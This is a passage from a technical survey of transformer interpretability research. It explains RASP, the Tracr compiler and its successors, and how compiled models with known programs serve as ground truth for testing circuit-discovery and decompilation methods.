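The `select` operation produces a matrix, called a selector, in which each row marks the positions that one position reads from. The `aggregate` operation then averages the values at those positions. For example, if each position selects all earlier positions and the values are 10, 20 and 30, the second position gets 10 and the third gets 15, the average of 10 and 20. The first position selects nothing and gets a default of 0. The selector corresponds to the attention pattern of an attention head, and `select` and `aggregate` together correspond to the whole head.

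When a selector picks exactly one position, `aggregate` copies the value there, so it can move letters as well as average numbers. For example, a program can reverse "hey" to "yeh" by having each position select its mirror image. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts how many positions each position selects. If each position in "hello" selects every position with the same letter, including itself, the counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

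RASP also excludes things that a transformer can't do. It has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each entry in a selector can depend on only one pair of positions.

The program's structure shows how many layers and heads a transformer needs to run it, because an aggregation has to happen in a later layer than everything it depends on. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks. The best of four attempts reached over 99.5% accuracy on every task except ranking letters by frequency, where it reached 96%. Removing a layer often made accuracy much worse. Average accuracy at reversing a word, for example, fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. Accuracy at sorting hardly fell, apparently because the smaller network instead counted how often each letter of its small alphabet occurred. So a RASP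 program shows one way a transformer could do a task, but training may find a different one.

Weiss and colleagues could turn a program into a plan of layers and heads, but they did not calculate the weights.

### Six steps from program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied the missing part. They worked mostly at Google DeepMind, released their compiler in January 2023 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference later that year. Their main example is a program called `frac_prevs`, which gives, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It has three lines:

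- `is_x = (tokens == "x")` returns 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere.
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` makes each position select itself and all earlier positions.
- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions.

Tracr converts such a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph. The built-in s-ops are the starting points, each operation is a node, and the output is the end point.
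2. It works out which values each node can take. The user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length of the input, so the list is always finite. With at most three tokens, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The method is approximate and may list values that never occur, but it doesn't miss any.
3. It translates each node separately. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention block.
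4. It assigns the blocks to layers. Attention and MLP layers have to alternate, and each block has to come after the blocks it depends on. Tracr uses rules of thumb to do this, so the model is always correct but sometimes has more layers than necessary.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all other variables, and stacks the blocks into a complete model.
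6. It converts the model into ordinary weight matrices, merging blocks that share a layer.

Tracr uses an intermediate language called Craft, much as ordinary compilers usually translate a program into assembly language before producing machine code. Craft labels each row and column of a weight matrix, so the compiler can specify a component that reads `is_x` and writes `frac_prevs` without tracking their positions in the matrix. Only the sixth step depends on a particular software library for transformers. The final model is a standard GPT-style transformer, except that it lacks layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most real transformers.

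### Encodings, lookup tables and attention heads

Tracr stores variables in two ways. A categorical variable gets one dimension for each value it can take, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. If the vocabulary is a, b, c and x, the token "c" is (0, 0, 1, 0). A numerical variable gets a single dimension, which holds the number. Categorical encoding uses more dimensions, but queries and keys require it. Averages need numerical encoding, because the average of "a" and "c" isn't a letter.

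For categorical variables, an MLP block works as a lookup table. With one input, each possible value activates its own hidden neuron, whose outgoing weights write the right answer into the residual stream. With two inputs, the block needs a neuron for each pair of values. If $u$ is 1 when the first variable has the value "a", and $v$ is 1 when the second has the value "b", then a neuron that computes

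$$\max(0,\; u + v - 1)$$

is active only when both conditions hold. Two variables with 20 values each therefore need 400 such neurons. For numerical variables, the first part of the block sorts the input into narrow ranges and the second part writes the output for each range. Tracr places the ranges around the values it listed in the second step.

An attention head uses two matrices. The query-key matrix determines how much attention each position pays to every other, and the output-value matrix determines what the head copies and where it writes the result. Tracr first builds a query-key matrix that gives position $j$ a score of $s_{ij} = 1$ if position $i$ selects it, and 0 otherwise. For `frac_prevs`, this matrix is

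$$\tilde W_{QK} = \sum_{k \le q} e_q\, e_k^{\top},$$

where $e_q$ is the vector with a 1 in the dimension for position $q$.

A transformer doesn't use these scores directly. It applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. This causes two difficulties. Unselected positions would still get some attention, and a position that selects nothing would have to attend to something anyway. Tracr solves the first by multiplying all scores by 100, a factor known as the inverse temperature. To solve the second, it requires every input to start with a special beginning-of-sequence token, which it normally gives a score of 1/2. The attention weights are then

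$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{100\, s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{100\, s_{ik}}}.$$

If position $i$ selects $n$ tokens, each has a numerator of $e^{100}$, about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times the special token's $e^{50}$. Each selected token then gets almost exactly $1/n$ of the attention, as `aggregate` requires. If position $i$ selects nothing, $e^{50}$ is by far the largest term, so the special token gets nearly all the attention. The special token's value is 0 for a variable such as `is_x`, so the head returns RASP's default. Lindner and colleagues chose this design for convenience, but they note that trained transformers sometimes use the first token in a similar way.

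### The input "x a c x", layer by layer

When Tracr compiles `frac_prevs` for a vocabulary that includes a, b, c and x, the resulting model has a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input tokens, their positions, and a constant 1 that other components can use. The other two hold the values of `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Tracr's layers always come in pairs, starting with attention, so the model has four layers although the program needs only two.

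The table shows the two computed variables after each stage, at the positions of the four tokens:

| Stage | Action | `is_x` | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Writes the tokens and positions | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention 1 | None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| MLP 1 | Writes 1 wherever the token is "x" | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention 2 | Averages `is_x` up to each position | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
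| MLP 2 | None | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

At the last token, the second attention layer gives each of the four positions a weight of 1/4. The output-value matrix reads `is_x`, so the head adds up

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac14 \cdot 1 = \tfrac12$$

and writes the result into the `frac_prevs` dimension, where the output layer reads it.

A researcher can check a tool's explanation of this model in detail. The explanation is wrong if its circuit includes the first attention layer, which does nothing, or leaves out the first MLP, without which the second attention layer would have nothing to average.

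### Counting and sorting

Counting takes more ingenuity, because attention produces averages and an average doesn't reveal how many things went into it. Tracr gets the count from the beginning-of-sequence token. For this purpose, the special token gets a score of 1, the same as a selected token. If a position selects $w$ tokens, the attention splits evenly among $w + 1$ places. The head reads a variable that is 1 at the special token and 0 everywhere else, so its output is

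$$x = \frac{1}{1+w}.$$

An MLP then recovers the count as $w = 1/x - 1$. In "hello", each "l" selects two letters, so the head outputs 1/3 and the MLP turns this into 2.

Weiss and colleagues had already used the special token this way in RASP. They found that a transformer trained to count letters learned an attention pattern that matched their program's, which is some evidence that trained transformers use the trick too.

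To sort a list, the program counts how many of the other numbers are smaller than each number. This count is the number's index in the sorted list. In the list 3, 1, 2, two numbers are smaller than 3, so 3 belongs at index 2, counting from 0. One attention layer and one MLP compute these counts, and a second attention layer moves each number to its place. For lists with duplicates, a longer version of the program breaks ties by adding a small multiple of each number's position to the number.

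Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues described, though they had to modify some of the programs. One program checks whether brackets balance, using `frac_prevs` twice to compare opening brackets with closing ones. The two calculations are independent, so Tracr runs them in parallel, and comparing one type of bracket takes no more layers than `frac_prevs` alone.

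### What Tracr cannot express

A Tracr model returns one definite answer at each position, while a language model returns a probability for every possible next token. A language model's circuits often consist of parts that make some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less, and RASP can't express this kind of computation. In RASP, a position also either selects another or doesn't, whereas a trained head can give 70% of its attention to one word and spread the rest over several.

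The third restriction is on combining selectors. RASP lets a programmer combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not", but Tracr supports this only in simple cases where both selectors compare the same two variables. Other combinations, such as joining selectors on different variables with "or", are hard to compile.

Suppose that selectors A and B each give a pair of positions a score of 1 or 0, and a single head adds the two scores. The total is 2 if both select the pair, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. This is enough for "and". With a score of 3/2, the special token outweighs every pair with a total of 1, and every pair with a total of 2 outweighs the special token. For "or", totals of 1 and 2 should get the same attention, while a total of 0 should get none. But softmax gives a token with a total of 2 about $e^{100}$ times the weight of a token with a total of 1, so a token that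 both selectors pick takes practically all the attention. A smaller multiplier $m$ doesn't help, because

$$\frac{\text{weight of a total of 2}}{\text{weight of a total of 1}} = \frac{\text{weight of a total of 1}}{\text{weight of a total of 0}} = e^{m}.$$

The ratio on the left has to be close to 1, and the one in the middle has to be very large.

Lindner and colleagues prove that changing the query-key matrix can't solve this in general when the two selectors read separately stored variables. Apart from selectors that give the same answer for every query-key pair, the only possible exceptions are selectors whose conditions each split into one condition on the query and another on the key.

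A programmer can get around the problem by creating a new variable that holds a pair of values, but combining two variables with 50 values each would take 2,500 dimensions. Lindner and colleagues chose not to automate this in Tracr, partly because of the size and partly because the extra MLP blocks would break the one-to-one match between selectors in the program and heads in the model. That match probably matters more in a testing tool than the convenience of automation.

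The compiled models also use more dimensions than they need, because each variable keeps its own dimensions through every layer, even if the program uses it only once. The variables line up with the dimensions, so they are unusually easy to read from the activations. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream, which would hide the variables without changing the computation, or compressing it into fewer dimensions, which they tried on two programs.

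### A minimum bar

Lindner and colleagues proposed four uses for compiled models. The most obvious is building test cases, and eventually benchmarks, for interpretability tools. For example, a linear probe's good score is hard to interpret in an ordinary network, but in a compiled one the researcher can look up where the model represents the probed feature.

A second use is to check an explanation of a trained network by replacing part of it with a compiled version of what that part supposedly does. Other researchers had already done something similar by hand with a small transformer that does modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face). Replacing some of its components with idealised ones improved its performance, which is strong evidence for their explanation. A third use is to study a phenomenon in isolation, as Lindner and colleagues did with superposition, where a network stores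 more features than it has dimensions, so that features share directions. The fourth is to help people imagine how a transformer might carry out an algorithm.

The Tracr paper recommends treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation" of an interpretability tool. Compiled models will always be simpler than real ones, and they fit the way researchers already think about transformers, so a tool could succeed by exploiting these properties.

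They also warn that some methods might fail on compiled models because they rely on properties that only real models have. In a plain Tracr model, for example, no features share directions, so a sparse autoencoder has nothing to separate. Poor results there would be little evidence of how it does on a language model. "Minimum bar" is therefore slightly too strong as a general rule. It fits tools that claim to find the components responsible for a computation, since a compiled model clearly has such components, but a tool designed for the messiness of trained networks could fail the test and still be useful.

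### Learning a program instead of writing one

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) reversed the process by using gradient descent to train a transformer under constraints that guarantee it can be rewritten as Python code. Each attention head must read exactly one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and write its output to its own dimensions. The head matches each value of the query variable to a single value of the key variable. Gradient descent can't adjust all-or-nothing choices, so during training the model keeps a probability for each option and samples from these probabilities. The samples get closer to all-or-nothing as training goes on, and at the end the model keeps the most probable option for each choice.

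On short inputs, the method exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven RASP tasks, but it reached only 76% on ranking tokens by frequency. It did much worse with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, at one point falling more than 50 percentage points behind ordinary transformers. Friedman and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to training, since they could often write a perfect program by hand that their method failed to find. On a more realistic task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news reports, the constrained models scored 76.1 on the standard measure, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer.

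The learned programs are readable but can be strange. A person can write a sorting program with two layers and one head, but one of the learned sorting programs runs to about 300 lines and relies on rules of thumb. One of its heads, for instance, attends to a 1 when the program fills the early positions and to a 4 when it fills most of the later ones.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, found more serious faults when they retrained these models. Per-token accuracy had made some of them look much better than they were. The best addition model got 75% of tokens right but only 2.7% of complete answers. A letter-counting program got every test example right, but a formal verifier, which searches for inputs that break a program, found that it failed on seven copies of the same symbol. Reading the code showed that the program counted seven correctly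 but answered six, because no training example had the answer seven and so the program had no label for it. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained models were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

Such a fault doesn't make a model less useful for testing interpretability tools, because the ground truth is what the network computes, not what its designer wanted. A good tool should report that the model counts to seven and can't give the answer. By reading the code for the frequency-ranking models, Lee and colleagues could trace individual wrong answers, in which a correct count pushed the final score the wrong way, but they couldn't recover the overall algorithm.

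Other researchers derive programs from trained transformers or directly from examples. *Weights to Code* (2026) trains a constrained transformer and then fits formulas to its components, a method that also works for continuous quantities. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes rewriting small trained transformers in a dialect of RASP, for simple tasks where the network also works on inputs longer than those in its training data. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) search for a RASP-like program that fits a set of examples, without using a network. They also developed ways to verify such programs automatically.

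### Later compilers

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) addresses two of Tracr's practical weaknesses. Its compiler uses the same weights in every layer, so a program can loop by running the layer again. It also replaces the full lookup table with a list of rules. To check whether five letters form one of 1,000 known words, a full table needs an entry for each of the 26⁵ (almost 12 million) combinations, while ALTA needs 1,000 rules. One ALTA program turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations, yet the compiled MLPs need fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions. The longest commands take up to 512 layers.

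Shaw and colleagues also compared compiled programs with what transformers learn in training. To decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, a program can go through the string and flip a bit at each 1, which works for strings of any length. The transformers they trained behaved as if they used a different program, which counts the 1s and looks up whether the total is odd. These transformers failed when a string had more 1s than any in the training data. Shaw and colleagues say that ALTA shares many of Tracr's limits, including weak support for numbers and probabilities, and that compiled models may not resemble learned ones.

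Several other compilers serve mainly to show what transformers can compute. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) compiles programs in a language that resembles the if-then rules of cognitive psychology into transformers that generate text token by token. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes code that compiles a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, into a transformer that writes out its intermediate steps.

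Some recent systems put a general-purpose computer into the weights and supply the program separately. In March 2026, Percepta's *Field Notes* announced a transformer, built by Christos Tzamos and others, that runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. According to *Loom* (2026), which presents a similar machine, Tzamos's version has seven layers and a residual stream of 36 dimensions. These systems suit interpretability tests less well than Tracr does, because their weights are the same for every program. A tool that examined only the weights could at best discover the computer, not the algorithm it was running.

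Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM2*, put a compiled component inside a real language model. They trained a small story generator under strict limits on its arithmetic, then compiled it into 40 layers placed in front of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small chat model. Each hidden neuron in the generator outputs 1 if its input sum $z$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers, two ordinary neurons can reproduce this exactly:

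$$[z \ge \theta] = \max(0,\, z - \theta + 1) - \max(0,\, z - \theta).$$

The sums have to stay small because the chat model's number format represents every whole number exactly only up to 256. In the runs they tested, the compiled version produced the same characters as the original generator. They wanted to avoid running a separate story-writing service, but the method could also give researchers a large model with one fully specified part. That part would be easy to find, though, because it has its own layers and suppresses the chat model's output while it writes. The generator was also itself trained, so researchers would know its exact arithmetic but wouldn't have a readable program.

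AI agents can now write the weights without a compiler. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, gave coding agents a small transformer and forbade any training. The agents had to set each weight by an explicit rule, check the model on 200 examples and revise it. With Claude Opus 5.5, all 26 runs on 13 tasks, including multiplication and sorting, reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. For the greatest common divisor of two numbers $A$ and $B$, the agent used a version of Euclid's method, repeatedly replacing the pair with

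$$\big(|A - B|,\; \min(A, B)\big)$$

until one of the numbers is 0 and the other is the answer. The agents then made their models smaller, and the smallest perfect ones had a median of 166 parameters.

A compiler guarantees that the weights implement the program, but the only account of how these models work is what the agent wrote about them. To check those accounts, Mehta and colleagues had one session of the agent describe each model in at most 200 words and a fresh session rebuild it from the description. The rebuilt models for the 13 tasks were also perfectly accurate and had on average 1.7 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with about 2,000 times as many for models the agent built without a description. The descriptions therefore conveyed a lot about the design, but this check is weaker than a compiler's guarantee.

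*Compiling to transformers* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) points out that Tracr and similar compilers need a closed program, one that describes the whole algorithm, which limits them to transformers built by hand. Its new compiler accepts programs with free variables, which are parts the programmer leaves open. This is meant to make compilation applicable to transformers trained by gradient descent. Tracr is still in use; *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compiled RASP programs with it to obtain models with known workings.

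## The first tests against known programs

Within months of Tracr's release, other researchers used its compiled models to test circuit discovery, the automatic search for the circuit behind a task. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) compiled two of Tracr's example programs, `frac_prevs` and one that reverses a list. They also used three circuits that people had found by hand in trained language models. The best known is in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given the text "John and Mary went to the shop. Mary gave a drink to", the model predicts "John". Earlier researchers had traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

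### Scoring a circuit

Conmy and colleagues treat a network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and a connection from one node to another means that the second reads what the first wrote into the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 connections. Each one is either in the true circuit or not, so a discovery method can be scored much like a medical test:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{true connections kept}}{\text{all true connections}}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{false connections kept}}{\text{all false connections}}.$$

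Every method has a setting that controls how many connections it keeps. Moving this setting from strict to lenient traces a curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 if the method keeps every true connection before it keeps a false one. Random guessing usually gives about 0.5.

Conmy and colleagues calculate the area pessimistically, joining the measured points with steps instead of straight lines. Suppose a method returns only one circuit, with a hit rate $h$ and a false-alarm rate $f$. The area is then

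$$h\,(1-f),$$

so a circuit with half the true connections and half the false ones scores 0.25, although straight lines would give 0.5. A score below 0.5 therefore doesn't have to mean that a method did worse than guessing.

The circuits found by hand are doubtful as ground truth. The reference circuit for the John-and-Mary task has 1,041 connections, partly because Conmy and colleagues had to connect every head in one group to every head in the next. A method could therefore score worse for leaving out a connection that does nothing. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably contain extra connections and lack some important ones. The reference circuits for the compiled programs have only 10 and 15 connections and come from the programs themselves.

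### How the methods choose connections

The main method Conmy and colleagues proposed is automatic circuit discovery, or ACDC. It needs a set of prompts that show the behaviour and a matching set of corrupted prompts that don't, such as sentences with three different names. It then works backwards through the network:

1. It starts at the output with every connection in place.
2. It takes one connection into the current node and replaces the value passing along it with the value from a corrupted prompt.
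3. It measures how much further this moves the output from the full network's output.
4. If the change is smaller than a threshold $\tau$, it removes the connection for good. Otherwise it puts the connection back.
5. When it has tested every connection into that node, it moves on to an earlier one.

If $G$ is the full network, $H$ the current circuit and $H'$ the circuit without the connection, the rule is to remove the connection when

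$$D(G, H') - D(G, H) < \tau.$$

For language models, $D$ is usually the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For the compiled programs, it is the distance between the two output lists. On a task where GPT-2 Small completes a range of years, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which people had already found by hand. But ACDC has to run the network again for each test, and some of the larger searches took several hours even on this small model.

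Subnetwork probing looks for all the components at once. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, developed it to find parts of a network that hold linguistic information, and Conmy and colleagues adapted it. Each component $i$ gets a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which mixes its normal activation with its corrupted one:

$$a_i = m_i\, a_i^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_i)\, a_i^{\text{corrupted}}.$$

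Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the original while minimizing a penalty for each nonzero mask. A mask could settle at a value like 0.4, which gives little indication of whether the component belongs to the circuit. The method therefore adds random noise during training, stretches the result to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and clips it to between 0 and 1 (*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, 2025). This makes values of exactly 0 and 1 common. At the end, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1, and a connection counts as kept if both components it joins are kept.

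Edge attribution patching avoids both the repeated runs and the training. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of corrupting a connection from the slope of the performance measure $L$:

$$\Delta_e = (e^{\text{corrupted}} - e^{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e^{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $e$ is the value passing along the connection. Two forward passes, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, and a single backward pass give this estimate for every connection. The method keeps the connections whose estimates are largest in absolute value. It can't use the KL divergence from the original output, because before any change is made that divergence is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero.

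Edge attribution patching had the highest AUC on two of the three hand-found circuits, and ACDC had the highest on the other. This is odd, because edge attribution patching's estimates of each connection's effect were not very accurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the effects that Syed and colleagues measured by replacing the values. The imperfect reference circuits may partly explain why the method still scored well. On the Python documentation task, running ACDC on the connections that edge attribution patching had kept gave better results than edge attribution patching alone.

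The methods can also disagree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Suppose two connections carry the same information and either one is enough. ACDC removes the first and then has to keep the second. Edge attribution patching tests each connection with the other still in place, so it may give both a score near zero. Which answer is wrong depends on whether the circuit is supposed to include backups.

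### ACDC on two compiled programs

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and subnetwork probing on the compiled programs, along with HISP, an older pruning method that does much the same calculation as edge attribution patching but for whole components. They tried two kinds of ablation, replacing activations with values from another input or with zero. These are the AUCs for identifying connections:

| Method | `frac_prevs`, other input | `frac_prevs`, zero | Reverse, other input | Reverse, zero |
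|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

With zero ablation, ACDC found both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. It did badly on the reversal program when activations were replaced with values from another input, the method Conmy and colleagues generally prefer. They write in the main text that ACDC beat both rivals on that program, but in their table this holds only for zero ablation. ACDC's lead over subnetwork probing also depends on scoring the connections between components. When they scored whole components instead, both methods got 1.000 on both programs with zero ablation.

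The perfect scores are probably due in large part to how Tracr builds a model. A compiled component that the program doesn't use outputs nothing, so setting its output to zero has no effect. In a trained network, zero is an arbitrary value that a component may never produce. Zero ablation worked perfectly on the compiled models, but when Conmy and colleagues switched to it for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 Small, ACDC's AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.539.

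The method isn't the only cause of the low scores, either. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the ablation partly defines what a circuit has to do. Replacing a value with one from another input removes only the information that differs between the inputs. Token positions are the same in every input of a given length, so a connection that carries only positions can look useless under this ablation, even though the program can't run without it. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the positions in their corrupted inputs to avoid this problem, but ACDC still did poorly. According to Miller and colleagues, even the correct circuit for `frac_prevs` depends on the ablation. If the answer key suits zero ablation, a method tested with a different ablation can be marked wrong for finding the circuit that is correct under that ablation.

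The experiment showed that ACDC can recover a known circuit exactly, at least in a tiny model with a suitable ablation, but it didn't establish which method is best. Changing the ablation can still reverse the ranking of methods, which is why *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, runs several checks on each circuit.

Later methods have mostly had perfect scores on programs of this kind:

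| Work | Compiled programs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) | Fraction of a token, reversing, sorting, sorting by frequency | AUC of 1.0 on all four |
| *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) | `frac_prevs`, reversing | Both circuits exactly right |
| *Circuit Compositions* (2024) | Copying, reversing, swapping | Every neuron in all three circuits |

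The sparse-autoencoder result is less impressive than it looks, because an attention component counted as part of the circuit if it wrote anything significant to the residual stream. The method therefore only had to identify the components that do something. A compiled model performs a single task and its circuit is always active, so the researchers couldn't compare inputs that need the circuit with inputs that don't. *Circuit Compositions* also includes a program that was right only 42% of the time once compiled. The circuit that the paper's method found reproduced the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, as a good explanation should.

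Programs this small can still expose a broken method, but they no longer show which of the good methods is better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also notes continuing doubts about whether results on synthetic models carry over to trained ones.

### More programs, and a model that reads weights

Larger tests were difficult partly because few people could write RASP. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to get language models to write it. They checked whether each program ran, matched an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, passed Tracr's own validator, and compiled, and then whether the compiled transformer gave the right answers on the same inputs. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 57 of 101 programs correctly, mostly the easier ones, even with 20 examples in its prompt and five attempts at each program. It could write 96% of the 101 programs in Python. By 2026,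 the coding agents that Mehta and colleagues tested could set a transformer's weights without a compiler.

Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the missing programs by hand and released 121 programs with their compiled transformers. Most programs use three to ten RASP operations, but the longest uses 43, and the largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters. They recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because it is small and a method tuned on it could depend on the unusually sparse weights that Tracr produces. Another paper, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), describes retraining 30 of the models to make them more realistic and keeping the eight that passed a check.

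Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used the compiler to produce pairs of programs and weights, since enough of these might train a network to turn weights back into programs. They generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines by repeatedly choosing a RASP operation and giving it inputs from the variables available so far. Their decompiler is a transformer adapted from OpenAI's speech-to-text model, Whisper. It takes each weight matrix of the compiled model as one token and writes the program piece by piece.

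On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced the original exactly 26% of the time, and 73% of its programs gave the same outputs as the original. Some differences were trivial. In one case, the decompiler wrote "the absolute value of $x$" where the original had "$x$ if $x$ is positive, otherwise 0", but $x$ was a count and so never negative. Matching outputs is a weak test of whether a program describes the weights, however. In a sample of 10,000 of the generated programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, while only about 5% had duplicate code. The true rate of correct descriptions therefore lies between 26% and 73%.

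Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that this is far from reading a trained network. Tracr's weights are mostly zeros in regular patterns, while trained weights are dense and look disorderly. The test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, so the decompiler was never tested on any other kind. The decompiler also had about 1,000 times as many parameters as the models it could read. Even a correct decompilation could take a person several minutes to understand, because the random programs don't do anything a programmer would want.

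Bakalova used a different method that does work on some trained transformers. It first rewrites the whole transformer as a long program, rather than teaching a network to guess the program. This long program behaves the same as the transformer, apart from a simplifying assumption about layer normalisation. The method then removes parts, checks by intervention that the behaviour stays the same, and replaces learned components with simple operations where possible.

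### Networks trained on a hidden program

In February 2023, Casper set a different kind of test with a known answer. He wrote two secret programs that assign labels, trained an ordinary network on the labels from each, and challenged researchers to recover the programs by studying the networks. He explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he wanted a problem the researchers couldn't cherry-pick. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both challenges during a weekend-style research contest and solved the first completely.

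The first network sorted MNIST images, small pictures of handwritten digits, into two classes. It agreed with the secret program on about 96% of test images. Casper had supplied a picture of a 1 as a hint. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges EIS VII*, first plotted the activations of the network's 200-neuron layer along the two directions in which they varied most. The images formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the two arms. They then applied feature visualisation to each neuron, and many of the resulting pictures looked like a 1 or its negative, with light and dark reversed. When they put the hint and its negative through the network, the hint landed at the far end of one arm and the negative landed on the other arm.

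By trial and error, they arrived at a rule. Multiply each pixel of an image $x$ by the matching pixel of the hint $c$ minus one half, and add up the results. Images with a middling total belong to class 0, and those with a high or low total belong to class 1. This matched 96.2% of the network's labels. The secret program had used something that sounds different, the total difference between the image's pixels and the hint's, with middling differences again giving class 0. But if every pixel of the hint is either 0 or 1, and the image's pixels lie between 0 and 1, then

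$$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = \sum_i c_i - 2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac12\right).$$

The two rules then differ only in their cut-offs. Real MNIST images have some grey pixels, so the match is approximate, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had essentially found the program.

They also tested their account of how the network applied the rule. They had identified 48 neurons that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing. Zero ablation gave misleading results because the neurons for the negative are normally below zero, and setting them to zero pushed almost every image into class 1. Replacing each neuron's activation with its lowest value worked as expected. Disabling the 1-detectors this way reduced performance on images resembling the hint to chance and barely affected the others. For a stricter test, they used causal scrubbing, which replaces each activation with one from another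 input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. About 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability but regretted giving the hint. It had let someone else find the labelling rule just by playing with the network, without learning anything about the mechanism.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers, $x$ and $y$, each from 0 to 112. The secret program computed a score $z$, starting from 0:

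- add 3 if $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$;
- subtract 2 if $y^2 < 600\sqrt{x}$;
- round $x^{1.5}$ down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, and add that remainder minus 5;
- add 5.5 if $y < 133 - x$ and the score so far is below −3.

The label was 1 if the final score was at least 0, and 0 otherwise. On a grid of all 12,769 pairs, the labels form curved regions crossed by irregular stripes. The transformer labeled 98.6% of the pairs correctly.

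Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no sign of these formulas in the network. When they fixed the attention pattern at its average, the network still gave the same output 92.9% of the time. After the attention layer, two directions in the residual stream contained most of the information needed for the label. Each direction acted as a filter over the grid, and the network output 1 when an input passed both. The MLP layer mostly just combined the two filters. In the causal scrubbing tests, performance stayed at about 94%. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had mostly memorised the shapes in its training data and filled in the gaps, so the original program could not be read from its weights.

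The stripes show how this is possible. They come from the third step, which depends only on $x$. A person would need the formula to predict them, but a network can store one value for each of the 113 possible numbers instead of computing $x^{1.5}$.

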